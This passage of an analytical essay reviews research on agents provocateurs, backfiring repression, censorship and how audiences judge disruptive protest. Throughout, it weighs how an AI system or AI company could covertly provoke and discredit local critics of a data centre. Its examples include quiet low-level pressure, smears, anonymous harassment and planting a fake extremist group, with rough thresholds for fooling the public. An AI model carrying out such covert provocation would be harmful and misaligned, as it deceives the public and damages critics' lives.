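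The clearest evidence of provocation concerns Mark Kennedy, an officer in the national unit who spent seven years among environmental activists. In 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of twenty people who had planned to occupy a power station, because prosecutors had not disclosed evidence about his role. The judges wrote that the evidence appeared to show him as an enthusiastic supporter of the plan and "arguably, an agent provocateur", but they did not find that he was one. A more serious allegation concerns another officer, Bob Lambert. The MP Caroline Lucas told Parliament in 2012 that an activist had accused him of planting an incendiary device in a department store in 1987. Lambert has denied it.

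Kennedy was exposed in 2010 after his girlfriend found a passport in his real name. In 2013 a former officer, Peter Francis, revealed that the Special Demonstration Squad had spied on the family of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager murdered by racists in 1993. According to the Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Formation of the Special Operations Squad*, an official review of the Lawrence case concluded in 2014 that a public inquiry might be better placed to reach definitive findings.

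Sir John Mitting, who chairs the inquiry, published his first findings in 2023. He concluded that only three of the groups the squad infiltrated between 1968 and 1982 were justified targets and that the police should have disbanded the squad in the 1970s, according to *The end did not justify the means*, a summary by Garden Court Chambers barristers who act in the inquiry. But in *Tranche 1 Interim Report*, Mitting declined to say whether the squad was a conservative state's instrument for suppressing radical politics, because he thought another opinion based on limited evidence would serve no useful purpose.

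The inquiry has finished hearing open evidence on the squad, and Police Spies Out of Lives expects a final report in 2027. The rest of its work is in doubt. In July 2026 the Home Office opened a consultation, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026), on the inquiry's structure and scope. People the police had spied on boycotted the questionnaire as "rigged" and published their own report in November. They accuse ministers of preparing to shut the inquiry down, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026). The remaining work includes Kennedy's unit, so the inquiry might end without examining the best evidence of provocation.

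### The Internet Research Agency

Staff at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media and ran accounts on both sides of divisive issues such as immigration, policing and religion. In May 2016 the agency used two of its Facebook pages to advertise opposing rallies in Houston at the same place and time. Heart of Texas advertised a rally against the "Islamization" of the state, and United Muslims of America advertised one to "save Islamic knowledge". A small group came to protest outside an Islamic centre, a larger crowd came to oppose them, and the two sides shouted at each other. Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, put the agency's costs at about $200. Nobody knows how many of the people there would have come without the agency's advertising.

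In November 2016 the agency promoted rallies in New York for and against Donald Trump on the same day. It apparently did not mind which side looked worse. A foreign government may be content if Americans think worse of each other, whereas the data centre company's plan works only if the audience blames the residents.

Journalists had described the agency's work by 2015, and Facebook announced in September 2017 that it had found accounts and advertisements probably run from Russia. In February 2018, American prosecutors charged the agency, twelve of its staff, its backer Yevgeny Prigozhin, and two of his companies. No court ever tried the individuals. Prigozhin denied involvement for years but admitted in 2023 that he had founded and run the agency, so there is no longer serious dispute about who was behind it.

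Its effect on opinion seems to have been small. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of about 1,500 Americans during the 2016 campaign to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump. The study found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact* (Bail, Guay, Maloney and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats on Twitter over a month in late 2017. It also found no substantial effect of interacting with the agency's accounts on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour.

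Neither study covers Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was very active, and neither provides much evidence about what happened to people who went to a rally. Both could also have missed a small effect. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have done most of its damage indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had worked.

### Did it work?

The FBI, the Stasi and the British police all did serious damage to people's lives, but it is less clear whether they got what they wanted. FBI field offices reported results for only 527 actions, or 22% of those approved. They reported so few even though they had instructions to claim a result whenever they were in doubt, and agents who reported a good one often received a commendation or a bonus.

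The Panthers declined sharply in the early 1970s, as the FBI wanted, but the forged letters were one of several pressures on them. Police had also raided their offices and arrested many of their members, and in December 1969 Chicago police shot dead Fred Hampton, the local leader who had negotiated with the Rangers. The FBI's San Diego office was trying to cause violence rather than prevent it.

The Stasi kept its opponents few and isolated for years, but some peace and human rights groups survived and helped lead the protests of 1989. Zersetzung, the Stasi's covert disruption of opposition groups, may have delayed the end of the regime, but there is no comparable case without it to test this against.

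For an AI system or its operator, these campaigns are much better evidence about dividing critics than about turning the public against them. Dividing critics took a lot of inside knowledge. Moore thought the programme against the Klan had worked better than the one against black nationalists because the FBI had more informers in the Klan. When agents warned Newton's brother by letter of a plot to kill him, he concluded from the details that somebody inside the party had written it. The FBI knew those details because it was tapping the party's phones.

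### The campaigns nobody exposed

All of this evidence comes from campaigns that were exposed by a burglary, the collapse of a state, or the discovery of a passport, which had little to do with how well the campaigns worked. Some campaigns that stayed secret may have worked better, partly because nobody noticed them, while others may have achieved too little to be noticed. The known cases probably overrepresent large bureaucracies, which employ many potential whistle-blowers and keep extensive records.

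Even bureaucracies leave incomplete records of these operations. Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry* reported in June 2026 that British police had destroyed files on antiwar campaigners, unions and several individuals before the inquiry could see them. In the United States, the Church Committee asked the FBI to list any similar actions it had taken after officially ending COINTELPRO. The FBI first replied that it had found none, then found two, and the committee discovered a third. Ruling out others would have required searching over 500,000 case files.

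## When does action against critics backfire?

Most attacks on peaceful opponents do the attacker very little harm. People who study nonviolent protest have tried to explain the exceptions since the 1930s, and their first explanations focused on the attackers' consciences.

In 1930 Mohandas Gandhi led a march to the sea to make salt, in defiance of a British monopoly. His supporters then tried to enter a saltworks at Dharasana. As they walked up, the police beat them to the ground with steel-covered batons. They did not resist, and more of them followed. The police kept them out of the saltworks, but the beatings did lasting damage to British rule. Richard Gregg, an American who had gone to India to study Gandhi's campaigns, named this effect "moral jiu-jitsu" in a 1934 book, after the martial art in which a fighter turns an opponent's force against him. Gregg expected that men who beat unresisting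 people would become disgusted with themselves.

Moral qualms apparently did not hold back the police who beat protesters at Dharasana, according to later research by the Gandhi scholar Thomas Weber, which the social scientist Brian Martin (2015) cites in *From Political Jiu-jitsu to the Backfire Dynamic*. The protesters' refusal to fight infuriated some officers, who hit harder. The beatings hurt the British because Webb Miller, a journalist for the United Press news agency, saw them, and his reports turned many readers in Britain and the United States against British rule in India.

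In 1973 the American scholar Gene Sharp explained backfire by how people other than the attackers react. He argued that violence against peaceful protesters can win over uncommitted outsiders, split the regime's allies and bring in more of the people who share the protesters' grievance, an effect he called "political jiu-jitsu". Two days after Russian troops shot peaceful marchers in January 1905, the finance minister told the tsar that the killings had damaged Russia's credit abroad as well as morale at home. Sharp thought the effect depended on protesters staying nonviolent, because an attack on violent people looks more justified.

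Sharp had little to say about peaceful protesters whose deaths changed nothing. Before the 1991 Dili massacre, Indonesian troops had carried out equally serious massacres in East Timor, and hardly anyone abroad reacted. Martin attributes this to attackers' efforts to prevent outrage, which usually succeed. An attack backfires only if people hear of it and think it unjust, so an attacker can avoid backlash by preventing either.

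### The Dili massacre

Martin groups the ways of reducing outrage into five methods. His main example is Dili, where the Indonesian authorities used all five and still failed.

| Method | What it involves | What the Indonesian authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Cover-up | Hiding the act, or keeping it too minor for the news | Cut electronic communications out of East Timor |
| Devaluing the target | Making the victims seem worthless or dangerous | The head of the armed forces called the marchers "scum" and "delinquents" |
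| Reinterpretation | Lying, minimising, blaming others, or framing the act favourably | Reported 19 deaths, later 50, and said that the marchers had weapons and started the violence; an independent inquiry found 271 deaths |
| Official channels | Inquiries and trials that give an appearance of justice | Held two inquiries and gave a few people short sentences, but tried no senior commander |
| Intimidation and rewards | Frightening people into silence, or giving them something to gain from it | Searched out independence supporters in Dili, beating and killing them |

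The cover-up failed because Western journalists were in the procession. Max Stahl, a British filmmaker, hid his videotapes in the cemetery, went back for them later and gave them to a friend to take out of the country. Officials in Australia, the only country that had recognised Indonesia's claim to East Timor, searched Stahl for the footage when he landed in Darwin. Once the footage was out, the other four methods achieved little abroad, where few people trusted the Indonesian generals' inquiries or shared their contempt for the East Timorese.

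News of the massacre mostly moved people who already had some connection with the issue. Members of solidarity groups campaigned harder and recruited others. Some members of the US Congress, who knew that their government aided the Indonesian military, sponsored resolutions to cut off this aid. The news did not change every audience. Most East Timorese already opposed the occupation, the soldiers saw nothing wrong with what they had done, and Australian officials went on defending Indonesia. Protests brought down Indonesia's ruler, Suharto, in 1998, nearly 80% of East Timorese voted for independence in 1999, and East Timor became independent in 2002. Martin (2026), in *When repression backfires*, says only that the reaction to the massacre "arguably" played a key role.

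An attack can also backfire when the victim is not a peaceful protester. Rodney King was drunk and had led Los Angeles police on a high-speed chase before they beat him in 1991. The same police had done much worse to others, but this time a man who lived nearby filmed it. At the officers' first trial, defence lawyers played the video to the jury and argued that police rules justified each blow, a tactic Martin calls reinterpretation.

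Martin acknowledges that his cases are biased. Successful cover-ups leave little to study, so most of what he knows about the five methods comes from attackers who at least partly failed. The model is also hard to disprove, because someone using it can explain any backfire as the methods failing and any lack of backfire as the methods working. Testing it requires many cases, including ones with no backfire.

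### Organisation, media and force

Sutton, Butcher and Svensson (2014), in *Explaining political jiu-jitsu*, examined cases around the world between 1989 and 2011 in which governments used extreme violence against unarmed protesters. If the protesters already had an organised campaign behind them, the violence was more likely to draw more people into the protests and lead members of the security forces to defect. Prior organisation made no difference to the reaction abroad. Within established campaigns, movements with their own traditional or online media were more likely to gain support at home and to cause the government trouble abroad. Sutton and colleagues also identified a selection effect in the data on campaigns, which probably leave out movements that ended with their first massacre. This would make backfire look more common than it is.

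Two days after Moldova's 2009 parliamentary election, protests in the capital turned violent. Gnedina and Dura (2009) wrote that month that the authorities had arrested and beaten protesters, journalists and opposition figures. The government also blocked some websites and television channels, according to Gallup. *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent* (Pop-Eleches and Way, 2021) uses survey answers from the same people before and after these events to compare parts of the country by how much repression took place there and whether people could watch independent television.

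In Moldova, the same kind of repression moved opinion in opposite directions depending on whether people could watch independent television. Where they could, they responded by rejecting the government's account, supporting opposition candidates and becoming slightly more willing to protest. Elsewhere, repression went with more belief in the government's account, more votes for the ruling party and less willingness to protest. Areas with and without independent television probably differed in other ways, which could explain part of the result. But Pop-Eleches and Way found a similar pattern in surveys from 134 countries between 2004 and 2016, so it is unlikely to be unique to Moldova. The Communist Party lost power there in 2009, though Hale (2013) cautions in *Explaining Moldova's "Twitter Revolution that Wasn't"* that much about the upheaval remains unclear.

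The amount of force also matters, but more force does not always provoke more resistance. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that civilians in a war zone care most about staying alive and cooperate with whichever side is more likely to keep them alive. Moderate government violence drives people to the rebels. Extreme violence can end a rebellion, even if it kills more innocent people, because the rebels lose supporters faster than they can replace them.

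Zhukov tested this on Chechnya, where Russia fought separatist rebels, using records of 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence between 2000 and 2012. He used the number of government operations in each of 14 districts in one month to predict the number of rebel attacks there in the next, adjusting for governments not repressing at random. With no government operations, his model predicts fewer than one rebel attack the next month. It predicts 18 attacks after 100 operations and fewer than one again after 250.

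A second model, which allows for a sudden break, places it at 187 government operations a month, where predicted rebel attacks drop from 297 to under 20. The 297 figure is suspect because no district in the data had more than 64 rebel attacks in a month. The average district had 17 government operations a month, so very little of the data comes from near the break.

The general shape of the curve has more support than the exact threshold. Zhukov repeated the analysis with four datasets that together covered 71 other countries. In 60% to 96% of the countries, depending on the dataset and model, rebel violence rose with repression up to a point and then fell. In a few, it only rose. Governments rarely go to extremes, so most recorded repression lies on the rising part of the curve. Zhukov thinks this may be why repression so often looks counterproductive.

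Governments that knew more about their opponents needed less violence to reach the threshold. The threshold was about 5.7 standard deviations above average repression in countries with many secret police agencies, compared with 11.5 in countries with fewer. Where people could discuss politics freely, the threshold was higher on three of Zhukov's four measures, which fits the results from Moldova. It was lower on the fourth, but the difference was not statistically significant.

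### When censorship draws attention

Censorship can backfire, most famously through the Streisand effect. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to have pictures of her home removed from the internet made far more people want to see them. China's blocking of Instagram in 2014 superficially resembles this effect.

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after sit-in protests began in Hong Kong, apparently to keep out pictures of police tear-gassing protesters. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) tracked Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, and the ban did not attract newcomers curious to see what the government was hiding, so they conclude that this was not a Streisand effect.

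Surprisingly, about 53% of users carried on despite the block. They could do so only through a virtual private network (VPN), which connects them through a computer abroad. In one day, an app called VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. By a rough estimate, between 8 and 16 million people evaded the block.

Those people could now reach everything else the government had blocked. New Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped by more than 600% that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages on banned subjects received about 160,000 extra views, and interest in the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown rose over the next day or so. The new Twitter users had not come for politics, as almost 80% of the accounts they first followed were in entertainment, the arts or sport. But by their second day, they were mentioning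 Hong Kong politics about as often as established users.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". People find a tool to keep doing something they are used to, and it also gives them access to everything else that is blocked. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram was still available, which is evidence against the obvious alternative explanation that the Hong Kong protests caused the jump in mainland China. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that a crisis can have a similar effect without a new ban.

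### Why the findings conflict

Ritter and colleagues reviewed 91 articles on responses to repression. Of the 58 on protest or violence, 35 found that repression increased it, 15 found that repression deterred it, and 8 found some of each. The remaining 33 were on public opinion. In 19 of those, support for the government fell, and in 14 it held steady or rose. These figures don't give the odds that a particular attack will backfire, because the review counts articles rather than attacks, and some articles may cover the same famous episodes.

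Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose police beat marchers, twice as many people march the following week, and most of the country tells pollsters the police were right. A researcher who counts marchers will report a backlash, while one who reads the polls will report that repression worked. The results also depend on which group is studied. *The Rebel Alliance Strikes Back*, a study of a black nationalist group called the Republic of New Africa, found that the organisation challenged the authorities more after repression, even though some members dropped out. *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty* found that in Zimbabwe in 2018, local repression made opposition supporters and people without a party more inclined to protest, but did not mobilise supporters of the ruling party.

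Researchers also disagree about why a backlash happens. Ritter and colleagues found three main explanations: people get angry, repression makes it easier for activists to organise, or people learn something about the government or the activists. Most of the articles they reviewed assumed an explanation without testing it. These processes can have opposite effects on protest. A woman who sees police beat her neighbour may become angrier but also learn that protest is more dangerous than she thought. Which effect is stronger may vary from place to place.

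Unrecorded repression can also mislead researchers. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, show that visible repression can fall while total repression rises, because a government that finds concealment easier will repress more and hide more of it. Records from Brazil's military regime fit this, as hidden repression tended to be higher when open repression was lower. In a hypothetical example, police beat 100 activists in public one year, then 60 in public and 80 in secret cells the next. A researcher with only the public figures would see repression fall by 40% when it had risen by 40%. If protests grew that year, the researcher might conclude that people protest more when a government relaxes. A government can also frighten activists so much that they never protest, in which case there may be no repression to record.

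These reasons explain much of the conflict between the findings, which are more compatible than they first appear. Open violence is much riskier for an attacker when the victims are well organised and have their own media than when they are isolated and nobody can hear them. Extreme force may change this, but few governments use it.

### Pressure too low to cause outrage

On Zhukov's curve, attackers are safe from backlash at two extremes, the most violent and the mildest. An AI company can't reach the violent extreme, but it can stay near the mild one by doing things too small for outsiders to care about. Martin treats keeping an act below the threshold for media coverage as a form of cover-up, even if the attacker hides nothing.

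China's handling of Google may be an example. After a dispute with the company in 2010, the government slowed Google's services for years before blocking them completely in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have weaned people off Google without giving them a sudden reason to get a VPN. They expect gateway effects mainly when a ban is sudden and people have no good substitute for what they lose and are unlikely to be punished for evading the ban.

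Legal pressure can build up in the same way. *Backlash Against Rights* (Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez, 2026) uses the term "veiled backlash" for campaigns to curtail policies or state agencies that protect people's rights. These campaigns tend to work cumulatively, and they can go unnoticed because their tactics look like ordinary legal activity.

Someone who wants to provoke critics can't use pressure that nobody notices. The act has to be bad enough to enrage the critics but too minor to trouble the audience. Moving a public hearing to a weekday morning might meet both conditions. The residents in the data centre example would be furious, but a voter who read about it in the local paper probably wouldn't mind.

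Critics and the audience can see the same act differently, partly because the critics remember all the earlier ones. They are reacting to the hearing, the insult on the radio and the four unanswered letters together. The audience hears about one incident at a time, if at all, so the critics' anger looks out of proportion. This helps the provoker only as long as nobody publicly connects the incidents. Wolfgang Templin did this on a small scale with the cards that the Stasi had sent in his name, and the burglars who took the FBI's files in Pennsylvania did it on a large one. In the earlier condition for when provocation is worthwhile, a small provocation lowers L, the loss if the audience blames the provoker, but does much less to reduce X, the loss if the provocation is exposed.

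An attacker can also misjudge how much people will tolerate. The opposition leader Benigno Aquino was killed on his return to the Philippines in 1983, which intensified opposition to President Ferdinand Marcos. Martin, who blames the Marcos government for the murder, considers it a miscalculation that helped bring about the 1986 revolution. A company that provokes its critics in small steps would be less likely to make a disastrous mistake, but it would have many more chances to be careless.

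It is hard to say how well low pressure works. Titova and colleagues' argument applies especially here, because acts chosen to escape notice are the least likely to appear in data. There is good reason to think that quiet pressure rarely backfires, but that doesn't show that it weakens critics, since some may just put up with it.

### Smears, lawsuits and online harassment

Martin believes his model applies well beyond violence. In *Theory and backfire*, he reports that attackers used the same five methods in cases ranging from massacres to dismissals from work. He also applies the model to censorship and sexual harassment. He notes that governments use dirty tricks to cause trouble inside campaign groups or harm their reputations, and says the methods are harder to observe when an injustice happens slowly.

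The two conditions for backfire probably apply to companies too. A neighbour will be angry that a company lied about the hydrologist only if she hears about the lie and thinks it unfair. The numbers apply much less well, because the studies of Moldova, Chechnya and the 1989–2011 killings all concern what police and soldiers did to people. Zhukov's threshold in particular depends on civilians fearing for their lives and rebels running out of recruits, so it gives no reason to think that a company could end a backlash by filing enough lawsuits.

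Smears, lawsuits and harassment also differ in how easily they meet Martin's conditions. A smear devalues its own target. People who believe that the hydrologist faked his figures will not think the company has wronged him, so there is no outrage to manage. He may end up with more sympathy than he had before, but only if he can both prove the story false and trace it to the company. Even then, people who heard the smear may never hear the correction.

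A lawsuit puts the company's name on a public document, so the residents can easily show who attacked them. A large firm suing a retired scientist also looks bad. But courts are slow and technical, and many people assume that whatever happens in them is fair. Martin gives these as reasons official channels reduce outrage even when they work properly. By the time a judge throws out the case, the board may have voted and the hydrologist may have spent his savings.

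Online harassment is much easier to recognise as wrong. A resident who receives forty threatening messages overnight can show them to a reporter, and most readers will be appalled, but they may not know whom to blame. The shootings in Dili backfired on Indonesia because everyone could see whose soldiers were firing. If the messages come from anonymous accounts, the company can condemn them too, and it loses little unless someone connects the accounts to it. Harassment also discourages people from coming forward, which makes the connection harder to prove.

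An AI company in a country with a free press can't switch off independent television, and the evidence from Moldova suggests that this makes open attacks on critics risky. But journalists still have to decide that something is news, and moving a hearing to a Tuesday morning gives them no footage comparable to Stahl's film of soldiers shooting mourners in a cemetery.

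## When does the public blame the protesters instead?

A company can provoke its critics without causing outrage against itself and still gain nothing. If residents lose their temper and the county board doesn't care, the company is no closer to getting its permit. Most research on how audiences judge bad behaviour by protesters covers protests that, as far as anyone knows, nobody provoked, so it is much weaker evidence of what people would think if they suspected a set-up.

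### Violent protest and white voters in the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied how black-led protests in the United States affected white voters. He used the Democratic vote share as a rough measure of white support for black interests, because most black voters supported the Democrats at the time. He compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties that had none. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

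Violent protests don't break out at random, and the places near them may already have been turning against the Democrats, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the protests' effect. In the wake of Martin Luther King's assassination on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests, nearly all of them within a week. Fewer people gather in the street when it rains, so the weather that week partly determined which counties had a riot nearby. Wasow estimated that a nearby riot lowered the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. Rain in the days before the assassination had no clear relationship with the vote, and neither did rain later in the month, when there were few protests. That makes it less likely that rainy counties voted differently for reasons unrelated to the riots.

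The rainfall estimates are at least three times as large as the 1.6 to 1.8 points that Wasow got from simpler comparisons of the same riots. Weather also covers whole regions at once, so there are fewer independent comparisons than counties. The smaller figures are probably safer to rely on, but even an effect of that size could have changed the election result. Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots, assuming that they had lowered Democratic support by about 2 points in the affected counties. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

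Wasow thinks the protests affected votes through newspaper and television coverage. In his model, police violence affects how much coverage a protest gets, but the protesters' conduct determines what the coverage is about. Reporters write about rights when police beat peaceful marchers, but about disorder when marchers are violent, even if the police are violent too. This would suit a provoker, because it could behave badly in public and still benefit as long as its critics responded violently. Wasow's closest test compared protests where only the police were violent with protests where only the protesters were, so there is less direct evidence about cases where both were.

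People on both sides of the civil rights struggle seem to have understood this. Movement leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because the local police chiefs had short tempers, so in those cases the movement was the provoker. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, deliberately kept his officers restrained. In July 1962 some of a crowd there threw bricks and bottles at the police, and the *New York Times* reported it on its front page. King and other leaders called off further protests and declared a day of penance.

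### A riot that won votes

Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found nearly the opposite in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* They studied the 1992 Los Angeles riot, in which 54 people died. It began after a jury acquitted the police officers who had beaten Rodney King. About a month later, people in the city and its surroundings voted on two ballot measures to fund public schools and universities, similar to a pair they had voted on in 1990.

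Enos and colleagues measured how much support for school funding had changed since 1990, then subtracted the change in support for university funding. They reasoned that voters linked public schools, but not universities, to the rioters' demands. On this measure, support rose by 4.9 percentage points across the Los Angeles basin, with estimated rises of 2.8 points among white voters and 7.3 among black voters. It rose more in precincts closer to where the riot started and barely changed in other large Californian counties.

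New voters probably account for much of the increase. In the week after the riot, 24,587 people in the basin registered to vote, compared with an average of 3,614 a week over the previous 20 weeks. Officials had extended the registration deadline because of the riot, so some of these people would have registered anyway, but the surge was larger than in other years. The new voters were more likely to be black and to live near the centre of the riot than people who registered just before it. In 2004 they were still voting about as regularly as the earlier group.

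The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Wasow measured how mostly white counties voted for president after years in which more than 750 black-led protests had turned violent. Enos and colleagues measured how people living near a single riot voted on their own schools. They suggest that one riot may win sympathy while a long series loses it, and that people watching from far away may have less in common with the rioters. Enos also told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s are hard to compare with today, because racial politics have changed and the destruction then was far greater. *How Urban Riots Influence Political Behavior*, on the 2011 London riots, argues that riots can help minorities by publicising their problems to larger groups, who may then vote for candidates likely to address them.

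The Los Angeles result also shows that an audience can blame protesters and still give them some of what they want. In a national survey during the riot, only 17% of white respondents thought that anger over the verdict justified the violence. Yet white voters near the riot moved towards funding the schools. A provoker who judged the riot by how many people condemned it would have wrongly concluded that it helped the rioters' opponents.

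### Roadblocks and spray paint

Critics of a company are much more likely to block a road than to burn down a neighbourhood. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protests that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, whether the movement was for animal rights, against abortion or against Donald Trump. They thought the acts immoral, felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less. Support fell even among people who would naturally sympathise, according to the press report *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020).

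In an experiment by two of the same researchers, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others that it blocked traffic, poured animal blood over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Average support for the group on a seven-point scale was 3.94 among those who read the peaceful version and 2.99 among the others.

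Whether the cause also loses support is less clear. In five of the six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, participants who disliked the protest also became less supportive of its cause. Later studies mostly did not find this effect. Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support for broader animal rights or climate goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful climate rally or protesters who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme protests put people off the activists, but there was no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement or for action on climate change.

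Just Stop Oil, a small British group, provides a test outside the laboratory. From 2022 to 2025 its members disrupted traffic, sports events and museums to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) report in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* that only 16% of the British public had a favourable view of the group. But public worry about climate change hardly changed during the campaign, and they found no lasting damage to support for the group's demand.

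The difference matters to a provoker because discrediting protesters is only useful if their cause depends on them. In the data centre example, the fence-cutting might discredit the residents' association but leave the town just as worried about its wells. The company would still gain if no other group was organised enough to oppose the permit, but it would gain much less if the county board had already read the hydrologist's figures.

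### When extremists help the moderates

Movements usually contain several groups, and the more extreme wing is called the radical flank. This flank can harm moderates if the audience thinks the groups are all alike, or help them by making them look reasonable in comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), an activist outlet, he found that radical action helped the moderates. But we can't tell from donations alone whether the radical action or the moderates' support came first, since radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already winning most of the support.

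Simpson and colleagues tested the effect in two experiments. After reading about the first animal rights group, everyone read the same description of a second, moderate one. Support for the moderates averaged 5.25 out of 7 among people who had read about blood on meat trucks, and 5.01 among those who had read about marches. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, support for the moderates averaged 73 out of 100 if the other group had damaged property and thrown stones at employees' cars, and 69 if it had not. Willingness to act for the moderates, such as by signing a petition, was also higher, at 53 compared with 49.

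The first group's violent tactics made the other climate group more popular, but its aims made hardly any difference, even when it called for an end to all fossil fuels within a year instead of a gradual phase-out. The effect of the violent tactics was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easier to see. With a longer gap, people might have remembered only that climate activists throw stones.

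Some evidence suggests that the effect also occurs in ordinary life. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for, and identification with, Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Berglund and colleagues describe the support from surveys like this as very small. The study also couldn't compare Britain with and without the protest, so something else may have contributed.

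Other experiments had less consistent results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, gave people invented newspaper articles about protests. In a British study about cuts to a university's sustainable catering, with 485 people, adding a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In an American study about fracking, with 455 people, the clearer result was that the radicals lost support. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, says the evidence on whether radical flanks increase public support is mixed.

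### Why planting fake extremists is a gamble

An agent provocateur who turns a peaceful group violent is exploiting the effect that Feinberg and colleagues found. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) quotes them as saying that "a small number of dissidents in the group may incite extreme actions in others". But if the audience decides that the violent people are a separate group, the agent may instead make the moderates more popular.

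In the animal rights experiment, extreme tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. Suppose people who see two separate groups raise their support for the moderates by 0.24, and people who see only one lower it by 0.95. The moderates would then lose support on average if more than about 20% of the audience saw one group. Nobody has measured how much support the moderates lose among people who confuse the two, so the real threshold could be quite different. But if it is anywhere near 20%, a provoker could reduce average support for the moderates without fooling most of the public.

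Opponents of a movement can try to make moderates and radicals look alike. In 2023 Grant Shapps, then Britain's energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour, like Just Stop Oil, opposed new oil and gas licences. Simpson and colleagues expect that successfully linking moderates to radicals would reduce the benefit to moderates and might even reverse it. They also expect moderates to benefit more if they openly distance themselves from the radicals, which the moderate groups in their experiments did not do. The outcome therefore depends partly on what moderates say once the plan is under way, which the provoker doesn't control.

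The size of the fake group matters too. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper, argues that weak radical flanks tend to help their movement by making its centre look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and confuse its message. If that is right, a small extremist group would be the easiest to fake but also the most likely to help the critics. A large one would do more harm, but many more people would have to keep the secret.

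Extremists can also attract attention to the issue that the provoker wants people to forget. In March 2023, 106 British newspaper articles mentioned oil or gas licences. By August there were 1,304, after a summer in which Just Stop Oil disrupted Wimbledon and a cricket match. Berglund and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and when coverage of the group was heaviest, it focused on the group itself. Still, if the data centre company secretly set up a militant group called Save Our Wells, any headline about the fence that named the group would also mention the wells.

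### How the story is told

Most people learn about a protest from someone else's description of it. In *More Than Reporting*, Edwards and Arnon summarise their research on how these descriptions affect public opinion. They found that when a protest involves both violence and mass nonviolent action, emphasising the violence could undermine the public support the protest needs. They point out that China wanted foreign reporters to describe the Hong Kong protests as the work of a radical fringe. In the town, a reporter could accurately describe either the fifty-seven people who held placards or the three who cut a fence.

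Berglund and colleagues found that newspaper databases most often classified articles about Just Stop Oil as "civil unrest", followed by crime. The right-leaning *Daily Mail* covered the group more than any other paper did, and 32% of its articles in one count used the term "eco-zealots". Over the same period, other campaigners sawed down cameras used to charge drivers of polluting cars in London. The paper called them "activists" or "vigilantes", and described one as a "maverick" father of two. Both campaigns broke the law, and the camera-cutters destroyed public equipment, so the researchers attribute the difference to the paper's hostility to climate protest.

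The activists also lost the chance to explain themselves. Berglund and colleagues sampled articles from April 2022, soon after the group appeared, and found that the great majority quoted an activist. By June 2023 the share had roughly halved, while quotes from politicians, affected businesses and annoyed members of the public had become more common. In a survey of 250 people that July, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand accurately. (The survey was not representative of the country.)

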